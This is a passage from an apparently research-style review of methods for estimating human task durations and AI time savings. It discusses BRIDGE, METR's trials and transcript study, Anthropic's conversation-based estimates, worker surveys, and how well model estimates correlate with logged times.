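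The method seems to work much worse outside software and security. An earlier version of the paper estimated that GDPval's tasks most commonly take about 4 to 15 minutes, while the professionals who supplied the public tasks reported a median of 5 hours. The professionals may have exaggerated, but hardly by a factor of 20 or more. Lenient grading could explain part of the gap. Gemini 3 Pro graded the AI systems' work without seeing an expert's answer, and tasks look easier when more attempts pass. AI systems may also find long office assignments easier than software tasks that take people equally long.

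Nguyen and Fithian point out that, even on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a difficulty in that range fits tasks whose durations differ by up to a factor of 15. BRIDGE's straight line still gives each task a precise time. They also note that human time predicts AI success poorly in some other domains, including video understanding, which makes it hard to infer human time from AI success there.

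Liu and colleagues randomly deleted 70% of the results and repeated the fit. The new difficulty scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals, which suggests that missing results do not seriously affect the ranking. This check does not test the conversion of scores into hours.

The team then used the method to track AI progress. They converted the ability of the best system in each two-month period into human time and found that time horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's result. This finding is only partly independent of METR's, though the team describes it as independent confirmation. The growth in ability comes from AI results on several benchmarks, but the conversion into human time comes from METR's data. If each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 4 instead of 2.26, the same growth in ability would give a doubling time of about 3.5 months.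 With a factor of 1.5, the doubling time would be about a year.

The argument for a straight line also relies on METR's trend. Liu and colleagues reason that if ability rises steadily over time while METR's time horizon grows exponentially, then ability must be proportional to the logarithm of human time. They checked the line against METR's task durations rather than simply assuming it. But they used an exponential trend to justify the conversion, so it is expected to produce an exponential trend.

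The circularity is complete if a forecaster uses BRIDGE's times to predict which tasks an AI system can do. Write *h* for a task's inferred human time and *H* for the system's time horizon, both from the same line. Then:

log *H* − log *h* = slope × (*θ* − *b*)

The constant cancels, so comparing the times is the same as comparing the ability and difficulty they were calculated from, and human time adds no information. If AI systems keep failing to read a chart that a person understands in ten seconds, BRIDGE may assign the chart an hour, and the forecaster will conclude that the systems fail because the task is long. The prediction of failure may be correct, but the hour would be badly wrong in any estimate of the labour that AI could save.

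Researchers can still use difficulty scores to make valid forecasts. They could fit the scores to older AI systems' results and test whether they predict which tasks newer systems solve. But to learn whether the time a task takes people predicts AI success, they need human durations that do not depend on how AI systems performed, such as recorded times or workers' estimates.

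## Estimating the time saved by using AI

To forecast how much labour AI could save, researchers need to know how long each task takes with AI as well as without it. They usually combine the two durations into one figure:

time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

A time saving of 50% means the work goes twice as fast, 80% means five times as fast and 95% means twenty times as fast. People normally do a piece of work only once, so either the time with AI or the time without it is hypothetical. If both times are wrong by the same factor, the errors cancel, but otherwise they can change the estimated saving a great deal. Suppose a task takes 18 minutes with AI and a researcher thinks it would take 90 minutes without, a saving of 80%. If it would really take 45 minutes without AI, the saving is only 60%.

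### Could AI halve the time?

Eloundou and colleagues had human raters and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for each O*NET task, with no loss of quality. They did not estimate how long the task takes with or without the model. Their question is easier to answer, because the answer can be the same for a one-hour report and a ten-hour one. The quality condition means raters should count the time a worker needs to check and correct the model's output.

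A yes rating can mean that AI saves anywhere from 50% to nearly 100% of the time a task takes, so the total saving is very uncertain. Suppose tasks rated yes fill 40% of a job's hours. If all the ratings are right and AI never slows anyone down, AI could save anywhere from 20% to almost 70% of the job's hours. It would save 20% if it only halved the time spent on tasks rated yes and didn't help with the rest. It would save almost 70% if it nearly eliminated the time spent on tasks rated yes and almost halved the time spent on the others.

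The cutoff can also rank jobs in the wrong order. If AI could shorten every task in one job by 40%, none of that job would count as exposed. If AI could halve the time spent on a quarter of the work in another job, 25% of that job would count as exposed, although AI would save only 12.5% of the hours.

### Percentage savings for parts of a task

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, ask for percentages instead. A language model split 19,281 O*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimated each subtask's share of the task's time. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated how much of the time currently spent on each subtask AI could save. The saving for a whole task is the average over its subtasks, weighted by time:

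time saved on task = Σ (subtask's share of time × time saved on subtask)

One of their examples is preparing a tax return. The steps in the table below are based on theirs, but the percentages are invented.

| Subtask | Share of time | Time saved | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review the client's documents | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Compute taxable income | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Enter the data | 20% | 90% | 18% |
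| Review the return | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| Talk to the client and authorize the return | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole task | 100% | | 52% |

Splitting the task shows where the savings come from, but it also requires new guesses about how long each part takes. If data entry took 10% of the time and dealing with the client took 25%, the total saving would fall to 43%, and the task would no longer pass the 50% test.

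Each model rated the time saved twice, once for what the technology can do and once allowing for practical obstacles such as regulation and cost. Dominski and colleagues kept the more conservative answer. They repeated the ratings for four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They then averaged the time saved with ratings of whether AI could finish the work alone and whether people retain an advantage at it. The average occupation's score rose from about 12 out of 100 before chatbots to 45 for agents, but because the score combines three ratings, a 45 doesn't mean that AI could save 45% of the time.

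The three models ranked tasks similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, but some consistently gave higher scores than others. That makes the ratings more useful for comparing tasks than for calculating hours. The scores for agents had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of workers in each occupation who use generative AI, compared with 0.71 for the increase in scores from the first stage to the last and 0.73 for a measure from Eloundou and colleagues. More detailed ratings haven't clearly improved predictions of who uses AI, though a worker can use AI often and save little time.

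### Estimating both times from a conversation

Anthropic estimated how long work takes with and without AI by having Claude read 100,000 conversations from its chat service. In one prompt, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would need to do the same work without AI, assuming they had the necessary skills, background information and tools. In another, it estimated how many minutes the user had spent, including time to type, read the answers, think and check the results. Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and took the median times for each task.

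According to these estimates, the work would take a professional about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI reduces that time by about 80%. For most tasks, the reduction is between 50% and 95%.

| Work in the conversations | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|
| Developing a curriculum | 96% |
| Compiling information from reports | 95% |
| Writing invoices, memos and other documents | 87% |
| Interpreting financial data | 80% |
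| Dealing with hardware issues | 56% |
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% |

For the curriculum work, Claude estimated 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it. Anthropic suggests that AI saves little time on diagnostic images because experts can already check them quickly.

The two prompts describe different people. A beginner who would have needed ten hours saves more time than Claude's figure for a professional implies, and a specialist who could have finished in half an hour saves less. The professional also starts with all the relevant background, whereas the user may spend part of the conversation explaining it, which would make the estimated saving too small. But Claude's estimates for software work tended to be too long, which would make the estimated saving too large.

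### From time saved to economic growth

Anthropic used these savings to estimate how much AI could increase the output of American workers per hour. It weighted each task by its share of the occupation's working time, as estimated by Claude, and by the occupation's share of total wages:

productivity gain = Σ (share of wages × share of time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

Anthropic's calculation uses Hulten's theorem from economics, which weights each improvement by the size of the activity it affects. METR (2026), in a note on measuring AI's effect on productivity, reduces the calculation to two numbers. Tasks in which people regularly use Claude make up about 11% of work by wages, and an 80% time saving makes them five times as fast. The gain is 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.18, which is 1.8% a year when spread over ten years. That would double the rate of productivity growth, which has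 also averaged 1.8% a year since 2019.

Using the logarithm assumes that people will do more of the work that AI speeds up. If they did the same amount of every task as before, saving 80% of the time on work that takes 11% of their hours would free 8.8% of their total hours. That is enough time for about 10% more output, or just under 1% a year.

Anthropic also assumes that everyone adopts AI within ten years, that AI doesn't improve during that time and that it saves no time on tasks missing from the sample. The first assumption raises the estimate, and the other two lower it. Software developers account for 19% of the estimated gain, while construction and restaurants contribute little because few of their tasks appear in the conversations.

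### Correcting for failed tasks

The original calculation treats every conversation as a success. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, had Claude judge whether it had completed the work in a million chat conversations and a million requests from software that uses Claude through its programming interface (API). Claude judged 67% of the chats and 49% of the API requests successful. They then multiplied each task's gain by its success rate:

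corrected gain = success rate × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

This reduced the estimated growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for chat and 1.0 for the API.

The correction may still be too small. For a task that takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 with it, correcting for a 67% success rate reduces the estimated saving from 80% to the equivalent of 66%. But if a worker had to redo every failed task from scratch, the average time would be 18 + 0.33 × 90, or about 48 minutes, a saving of only 47%. Appel and colleagues justify their formula by assuming that workers use AI only for the parts of a task where it works. This is reasonable if workers know in advance which parts those are, but less so if they discover a failure only at the end.

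They also considered what happens if the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit how much a worker can get done overall. For example, a teacher who uses AI to plan lessons faster still has to teach them. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the estimates corrected for failures fall to 0.8 percentage points for chat and 0.6 for the API.

The results depend heavily on how many rare tasks the calculation includes. Appel and colleagues count only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample of a million. They chose this cutoff because it reproduces the earlier 1.8 points, so the agreement between the two samples is not independent evidence for that figure. The cutoff is also close to the earlier study's minimum of 15 in 100,000. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations in a million would raise the estimate to about 5 points a year,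 before any correction for failures.

The newer chats would take an average of 3.1 hours without AI and 15 minutes with it, and the ratio of these averages implies a saving of 92%. The earlier average of 1.4 hours used medians for each O*NET task, which reduce the influence of very long conversations, so the higher average doesn't necessarily mean that people brought longer tasks to Claude.

### Applying the method to coding agents

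In February 2026, METR applied the same ratio to 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced software engineer with full knowledge of the project would need to produce the successful results. The estimates excluded failed or abandoned work and setting up the agent. The time with AI still included the staff's time on failed work, so the ratio already accounts for failures.

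METR measured the time with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. If someone supervised several agents at once, a window still counted only once. The method can miss time spent reading. For example, a developer who types a message and then studies the agent's code for half an hour may get credit for only ten minutes.

The speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, equivalent to time savings of 33% to 92%. The person with the highest speedup ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may explain some of the difference, but seven people are too few to tell.

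METR considers these figures a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff became. When several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days of work, all their answers were below the method's central estimates. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, which is 2.5 times the usual speed overall.

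### What randomized trials found

Trials can compare recorded times with and without AI instead of relying on a hypothetical time. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers were asked to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, some with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. The group with Copilot took 56% less time. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that such a basic program is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the AI's training data.

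Becker and colleagues ran a trial at METR using real work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After a developer had described a task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. The developers reported how long they spent on each task, and most recorded their screens. Becker and colleagues then compared the average times when AI was allowed and when it wasn't, adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take.

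Before the work began, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Allowing AI increased it by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. They knew their projects well, so they probably needed much less time without AI than a typical programmer would. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to mature projects with strict quality standards, so it is weak evidence of how much time newer agents could save.

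METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Allowing AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for the original developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it, a saving of 90%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. It considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the saving and thinks the true saving was probably larger.

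*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, supports part of this explanation. It estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, so the tasks they held back probably had larger savings too.

Some other trials measure output instead of time, and a percentage increase in output is not the same as the percentage of time saved. Becker and colleagues cite studies of real software work in which AI increased output by 14% to 51%. If the work was otherwise the same, each piece took 12% to 34% less time. Output can also rise without saving any time, for example if developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

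### What workers report

Surveys can reach workers who would never join a trial. METR (2026) asked 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which is equivalent to a 67% time saving. When METR asked respondents how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

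The gap suggests that people spend some of the time they save on less valuable work. Both figures may be too high, since the developers in the first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. METR also looked at seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two of its questions about value. Two of them had public work it could examine, and it concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and they may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

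*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and more representative survey of American workers, with about 5,000 people in each round. The researchers showed workers the ten most important activities in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. About two in five activities had adoption rates above 20%, but none exceeded 70%.

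These rates are important because conversation logs contain only people who use AI. Bick and colleagues write the total gain as:

total gain = Σ (task's share of work × share of workers using AI × gain for those workers)

If 40% of workers use AI for a task and save 80% of the time on it, the average saving across all workers is 32%, assuming that users and non-users would spend equally long on the task without AI. Anthropic's growth estimate instead assumes that everyone eventually adopts AI.

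The survey also casts doubt on how well researchers can match conversations to O*NET tasks. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in one dataset are labeled "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. If a lawyer asks a chatbot to improve a brief, the conversation may be classified as an editor's work. The estimated time saving could then be right for the conversation but assigned to the wrong task.

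### Work outside the chat

Anthropic's estimate of the user's time includes relevant work outside the conversation, but Claude has to guess how long that work took. Suppose a user spends 18 minutes in a chat on a task that would take 90 minutes without AI. Another 27 minutes of checking and rewriting afterwards would reduce the saving from 80% to 50%.

Workers often need to revise what AI produces, though usually not by much. Epoch AI, a research group, found in a survey that workers keep about two thirds of outputs with at most minor edits. They make larger edits to 27% and largely rework or redo another 5%. The amount of editing had no consistent relationship with the time savings workers reported, perhaps because people are willing to edit more when the original task was long.

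### Choosing suitable tasks

People tend to use AI for tasks where they expect it to help, so conversation logs could overstate the time it saves. METR's second trial could understate the saving because participants held back some of those tasks.

A developer might have three tasks that would each take an hour without AI, where AI would save 80% of the time on one and 4% on each of the others. If the developer uses AI for the first task and submits the other two to a trial, a researcher who reads the developer's conversation with the AI would find a saving of 80%, and the trial's result would be 4%. Both measurements are correct for the tasks they cover, but neither matches the 29% that AI would save across all three.

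The same problem arises within a single O*NET task. In METR's example, a user supplies source material and asks Claude to write a memo. Claude may reduce the time needed to write that memo by 80%, but the O*NET task also covers memos that depend on private conversations or months of experience. Applying the same saving to all the hours workers spend on memos assumes AI would help just as much with those.

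### Tasks nobody would have done without AI

When AI makes some work much faster, people do more of it. METR illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Work being compared | Documents | Code changes | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
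|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer did before AI | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 | 40% |
| What the engineer does with AI | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 67% |

AI saves 40% of the time on the old work and 67% on the new work, which are speedups of 1.67 and 3 times. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents multiplied by code changes, that value rises by a factor of 2.24. METR shows that the increase in value lies between the two speedups when people choose their tasks to create the most value and correctly judge how much AI helps. Transcripts record the new work, so speedups estimated from them tend to overstate the gain in value, even if both time estimates are perfect.

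The gap is widest for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. If someone uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, the transcript method counts nine hours saved. But if they would never have built the chart by hand, AI saved them no time, and they spent an hour they could have used for other work.

Work that people would not have done without AI seems to be common. METR's transcript study cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. One METR employee would not have made the equivalent of 3.5 out of 8 sets of code changes without AI. These would have taken about 47% of the total time for all eight without AI.

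Extra work also makes it difficult to infer productivity from output. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers originally spent half their time coding and AI helps only with code, a standard economic model gives:

increase in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's preferred estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes are costly. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines of code to do the same job, the estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The model assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

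Kwa gives examples of barely useful code from METR, including a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. Even this code should have some value if people use their time sensibly. Someone who chooses to spend an hour producing what would have taken 25 hours by hand must expect the result to be worth at least an hour of ordinary coding. Each of those 25 hours is then worth at least 4% of an ordinary hour, so the gain could be much smaller than the 96% time saving suggests.

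## How well the estimates agree with recorded times and with one another

A method for estimating task times can pass one test and fail another. It is consistent if it gives nearly the same answer when a researcher rewords the question, and it has good rank agreement if it puts tasks in the right order. The correlation between the logarithms of estimated and recorded times is a more demanding test because it also depends on the ratios between task times. A method can pass all three tests and still get the hours wrong. Forecasters need accurate hours to compare a task with an AI time horizon.

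The table below shows three sets of estimates for four invented tasks.

| | Recorded time | Tripled | Compressed | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Check an invoice | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 44 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Prepare a budget | 2 hours | 6 hours | 1.5 hours | 8 hours |
| Write a report | 8 hours | 24 hours | 2.9 hours | 2 hours |
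| Total | 10.7 hours | 32 hours | 5.6 hours | 10.7 hours |
| Rank correlation | – | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Log correlation | – | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |

The tripled estimates correlate perfectly with the recorded times, because multiplying every time by three doesn't change the order of the tasks or the ratios between their times. But every estimate is three times too long. The budget takes a person two hours but is estimated at six, so a system with a three-hour time horizon would seem likely to fail at it.

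The compressed estimates move each recorded time halfway towards the geometric mean of 64 minutes on a logarithmic scale. This leaves the geometric mean unchanged, and the correlations with the recorded times are also perfect. But the estimates add up to only about half the recorded total, because compression takes far more time off the report task than it adds to the short tasks. The swapped estimates add up to exactly the recorded total, although each one is wrong by a factor of three or four.

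### Claude's estimates and logged software work

Anthropic tested the consistency of Claude's time estimates on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. It varied the prompt's description of the worker, for example from an "employee with appropriate skills" to a "human worker" who is "competent in the relevant field". The log correlations between the estimates from different versions were 0.89 to 0.93, so the wording had little effect on which tasks Claude estimated would take longer. The correlations would be the same if every estimate were tripled, so they don't show whether the estimates are too long or too short overall.

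Anthropic also compared estimates with recorded times, using 1,000 tickets from open-source projects that tracked their development tasks in Jira. For each ticket, the developers had made an initial estimate and later logged the time they spent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, saw only the ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar work took.

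| Source of the estimates | Rank correlation with logged times | Log correlation with logged times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlations support Anthropic's conclusion that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than the developers', but the log correlations are much further apart. On a logarithmic scale, the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in recorded times and Claude's for 21%. Tickets of very unusual length affect the log correlation more than the rank correlation, so the developers may have been better at recognising the few tickets that would take minutes or weeks. Neither the developers nor Claude could reliably rank the tickets of ordinary length.

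Correlations this low leave large errors in individual estimates. Suppose the logged times are lognormally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the natural log scale, about the same as the durations in the MIT survey. If someone guessed the median time for every ticket, half of the guesses would be off by more than a factor of 2.75. After the best possible correction for bias, half of Claude's estimates would still be off by more than a factor of 2.5, and half of the developers' by more than a factor of 2.1. Under these assumptions, Claude can infer little about how long a ticket will take from its title and description.

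Asking Claude several times and averaging the answers would not help much, because most of the error is the same in every answer. If its estimates for tickets are as consistent as its estimates for conversations, with a correlation of about 0.9 between versions, averaging any number of them could raise the log correlation with logged times only from 0.46 to about 0.48 (0.46 ÷ √0.9).

The ticket test may be harder than the task Anthropic uses Claude for, which is estimating how long the work in a conversation would take. In that task, Claude can read the finished work and writes a few sentences of reasoning before answering. For the tickets, Anthropic told it to give only a number. The comparison may also overstate the developers' accuracy, because someone who has estimated four hours for a ticket may be inclined to log about four hours.

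Anthropic found higher correlations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for the older Sonnet 4, so newer models may do better still. But their estimates can be too high or too low overall, as those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were on the cybersecurity problems in the BRIDGE study.

All of these recorded times come from computing. The closest comparison outside computing is between workers' own reports and the times that Zeinali and colleagues recorded for GDPval tasks. It suggests that the professionals who supplied those tasks may have reported times that were too long.

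### Compression in model estimates

Anthropic found that Claude overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones, and that its estimates were much more compressed than the developers'. The correlations in the table do not measure this compression, because heavily compressed estimates can still have a log correlation of 1, as the invented tasks show.

Some compression is a sensible response to missing information. If a ticket says only "Fix login error", the job could take ten minutes or two days, and the best guess is somewhere in between. Even an estimator that made the best possible use of what it knew would therefore guess too high for the shortest tickets and too low for the longest. If its estimates have a log correlation of *r* with the true times, then on average:

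log(estimate) − average = *r*² × (log(true time) − average)

where the average is that of the logarithms of the true times. With Claude's correlation of 0.46, *r*² is 0.21, so a ticket that really takes ten times as long as another would get an estimate only 1.6 times as long. With the developers' correlation of 0.67, the estimate would be 2.8 times as long. Claude's estimates should therefore be more compressed than the developers' simply because it knows less about each ticket.

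Compression can also be a bias. A model might avoid answers above a day because they are rare in its training data, even when the ticket clearly describes a month of work. Researchers can check whether the compression is justified by grouping tickets by estimate and comparing each group's estimates with its logged times. If the tickets that Claude estimates at ten hours have a typical logged time of ten hours, the compression is justified, and stretching the estimates would make them worse. Stretching would help if those tickets typically took twenty hours, because the estimates would then be biased.

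Anthropic found that Claude's estimates were too long more often than too short. Missing information cannot explain this part of the results, because an estimator that made the best use of its information would be right on average.

Even if each cautious estimate is the best available guess, the estimates as a set will show too few very long and very short tasks. A forecaster who used them to count the tasks longer than a week would find too few.

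Giving Claude ten example tickets with their logged times did not clearly help. The log correlation rose by 0.02, less than the sampling error of about 0.025 for a single correlation based on 1,000 tickets. The rank correlation fell by 0.05. Claude can learn from the examples roughly how long tickets in these projects take, but not how much code a new ticket involves, which mostly determines where that ticket ranks.

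The examples could have improved the estimates without changing the correlations. If every estimate had been twice as long as it should have been, and the examples led Claude to halve them all, the hours would now be right and both correlations would be the same. Comparing average errors with and without the examples would be a better test. Ten tickets are also a small sample for calibrating the overall level of the estimates. If the natural logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 1.5, the geometric mean of ten times is typically off by a factor of 1.6.

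### How much recorded times vary

Recorded times also depend on who did the work. Kwa and colleagues compared the maintainers of a piece of METR's software with outside contractors on six real issues, four of which have times from both groups.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| One half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
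| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |
| Change the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |

An estimate of 90 minutes for writing the comments would almost exactly match the contractor's time but would be 18 times the maintainer's. Anyone who calls an estimate accurate therefore has to specify the worker.

The ratios vary by a factor of more than three, but the differences are all between 64 and 93 minutes. It looks as if the contractors needed a little over an hour to become familiar with the project and then worked at a fairly normal speed. If so, unfamiliarity might add an hour or two to a ten-hour task instead of making it 15 times as long. Four issues are too few to establish this, and the contractor's solution to the last one still needed changes before the maintainers could use it.

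A fixed orientation time like this would also explain why METR's contractors took longer than estimated on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from large open-source projects, and why the gap was largest for the easiest issues. Annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. An hour of orientation makes a five-minute fix take 13 times as long but adds only an eighth to the time for an eight-hour one. The estimates may have been accurate for the engineer the annotators had in mind, since the contractors knew the code less well.

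Test conditions also add time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR built a separate timing tool for the shortest tasks because its usual setup added from a few seconds to tens of seconds.

People with similar backgrounds also take different amounts of time on the same task. METR's timings for a single task are roughly lognormal, and its task durations would be about 25% longer if it used arithmetic means instead of geometric ones. For a lognormal distribution, a 25% gap between the two means implies that one person's time typically differs from the geometric mean by a factor of about 2. The true spread is probably wider, because averaging only a few attempts tends to understate the gap.

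For a single task, the choice of average can matter more than that. Suppose three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours, and a fourth gives up after 8 hours.

| How to summarise the attempts | Duration |
|---|---|
| Median of the successful attempts | 2 hours |
| Geometric mean of the successful attempts | 2.5 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the successful attempts | 3.7 hours |
| Geometric mean, counting the failure as 8 hours | 3.4 hours |
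| Arithmetic mean, counting the failure as 8 hours | 4.8 hours |

The geometric mean suits METR's purpose because Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts AI performance better than the arithmetic mean. An employer budgeting hours for a hundred such tasks needs the arithmetic mean.

Leaving out failed attempts is a larger concern. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded, and most people failed on many of the longest tasks. If those who failed would have needed more time than those who succeeded, the recorded durations are too short. But METR paid contractors in a way that encouraged them to give up early and move on, so many failures are weak evidence of how long a task takes. Counting every failure as a very long attempt would make the estimates too long.

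Some of METR's human times are not measurements. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no successful attempt under test conditions, using informal trial runs and similar tasks. METR set the time for another seven tasks at eight hours because it gave people eight hours to do as well as they could, and an AI system succeeds if it matches their average score.

### Comparing the sources

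Sources that describe very different kinds of work agree better on which tasks are long than on how long they are. The next table compares average durations from Anthropic's analysis of conversations with those from the survey by Mertens and colleagues.

| Job family | Claude's estimates from conversations | Workers' reports in the MIT survey | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 2.0 hours | 16.8 hours | 8.4 |
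| Legal | 1.8 hours | 10.1 hours | 5.6 |
| Education | 1.7 hours | 7.5 hours | 4.4 |
| Arts and media | 1.6 hours | 14.1 hours | 8.8 |
| Food preparation | About 0.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 5 |
| Healthcare support | About 0.5 hours | 1.3 hours | 3 |

In both sources, management has the longest average time and the two service families the shortest, but the survey's averages are three to nine times as long. Much of that gap arises because the survey's figures are plain means, while Anthropic averaged the median times for each O*NET task. The survey's overall median of 2.75 hours is only about twice Anthropic's overall average of 1.4 hours. The gap may also arise because people bring small pieces of work to a chatbot, while the survey's instances describe complete assignments.

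The gap is wider for the families with longer tasks. Compression in Claude's estimates would produce this pattern, and Anthropic warns that the true differences between occupations may be larger than it reports. But the table is not enough to establish that compression is the cause, because managers may not bring their longest projects to the chat.

The durations that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculated agree only moderately with Anthropic's estimates from conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The calculated durations agree more closely with workers' rankings, with a Kendall's τ of 0.50 to 0.66, which corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.85 if the underlying values are normally distributed.

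This test was easier than the one on software tickets, which may partly explain why the result looks far better than Claude's 0.44 there. A customer service representative can easily tell that answering a call takes less time than reviewing a policy, while two tickets for the same software may look almost identical. The workers also gave opinions about how long tasks take, and those opinions could be wrong in the same way as the model's estimates.

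Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assign more of the working day to a few tasks than Anthropic does, although they conclude that their time shares are somewhat more even. In their regression, one extra percentage point in Anthropic's share of a task went with 0.76 extra points in theirs (5.29 hours per seven-hour day). A slope below 1 can result from imperfect agreement alone, because the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is 0.49, so the standard deviation of their shares is about 1.55 times that of Anthropic's (0.76 divided by 0.49).

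### Can durations differ by more than ten to one?

Bouquet and Sheffi doubt that task durations within an occupation differ by more than a factor of ten, while the MIT survey's 10th and 90th percentiles differ by a factor of 50. These figures do not directly contradict each other, because the survey's range covers all occupations together and includes errors in people's reports.

In a lognormal distribution, a 50-fold range between the 10th and 90th percentiles means the logarithms have a variance of about 2.33, and a tenfold range means a variance of about 0.81. For a typical occupation to have a tenfold range when the overall range is 50-fold, differences between occupations and reporting errors would have to account for about 65% of the overall variance.

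That is possible. If reports are typically wrong by a factor of 2, errors alone would contribute about 21%, and average durations differ 16-fold between job families. But Bouquet and Sheffi's limit is stricter than this calculation because it also applies to the longest and shortest tasks in an occupation, not only the middle 80%. The survey also left out most physical work, which includes many of the shortest tasks.

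Researchers could settle the question by having several workers in one occupation report times for the same instances of every task. If five workers each reported on three instances of 20 tasks, the 300 reports would be enough to separate four sources of variation: the task, the size of the instance, the worker's habit of giving long or short answers, and random error. Bouquet and Sheffi's argument concerns only variation between tasks. Timing a few of the instances would show whether the workers shared a tendency to overestimate or underestimate.

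The MIT survey can't separate these sources, because almost every instance has only one report.

### Do the hours fit into a working year?

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a language model for task durations directly and multiplied them by O*NET's frequencies, the totals exceeded the hours people work. Compression, in which short tasks are overestimated and long ones underestimated, could be part of the reason if short tasks are also more frequent. Suppose a receptionist answers 2,080 calls a year at 3 minutes each and writes one 40-hour report. A model that estimates 10 minutes per call and 20 hours for the report overestimates the year's calls by about 243 hours and underestimates the report by only 20.

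Their final durations and Anthropic's time shares cannot be used to repeat the check, because both are designed to account for all the available hours. A real test needs durations from a source that did not use total hours.

The MIT survey's durations are far too long for farm labor contractors, whose seven tasks together occur about 1,960 times a year in Bouquet and Sheffi's data. O*NET places these contractors in business and financial operations, where the survey's average duration is 13.7 hours. At that length, their tasks would take about 26,900 hours a year, or 13 working years of 2,080 hours. Even at the survey's overall median of 2.75 hours, they would take 5,390 hours, or 2.6 working years.

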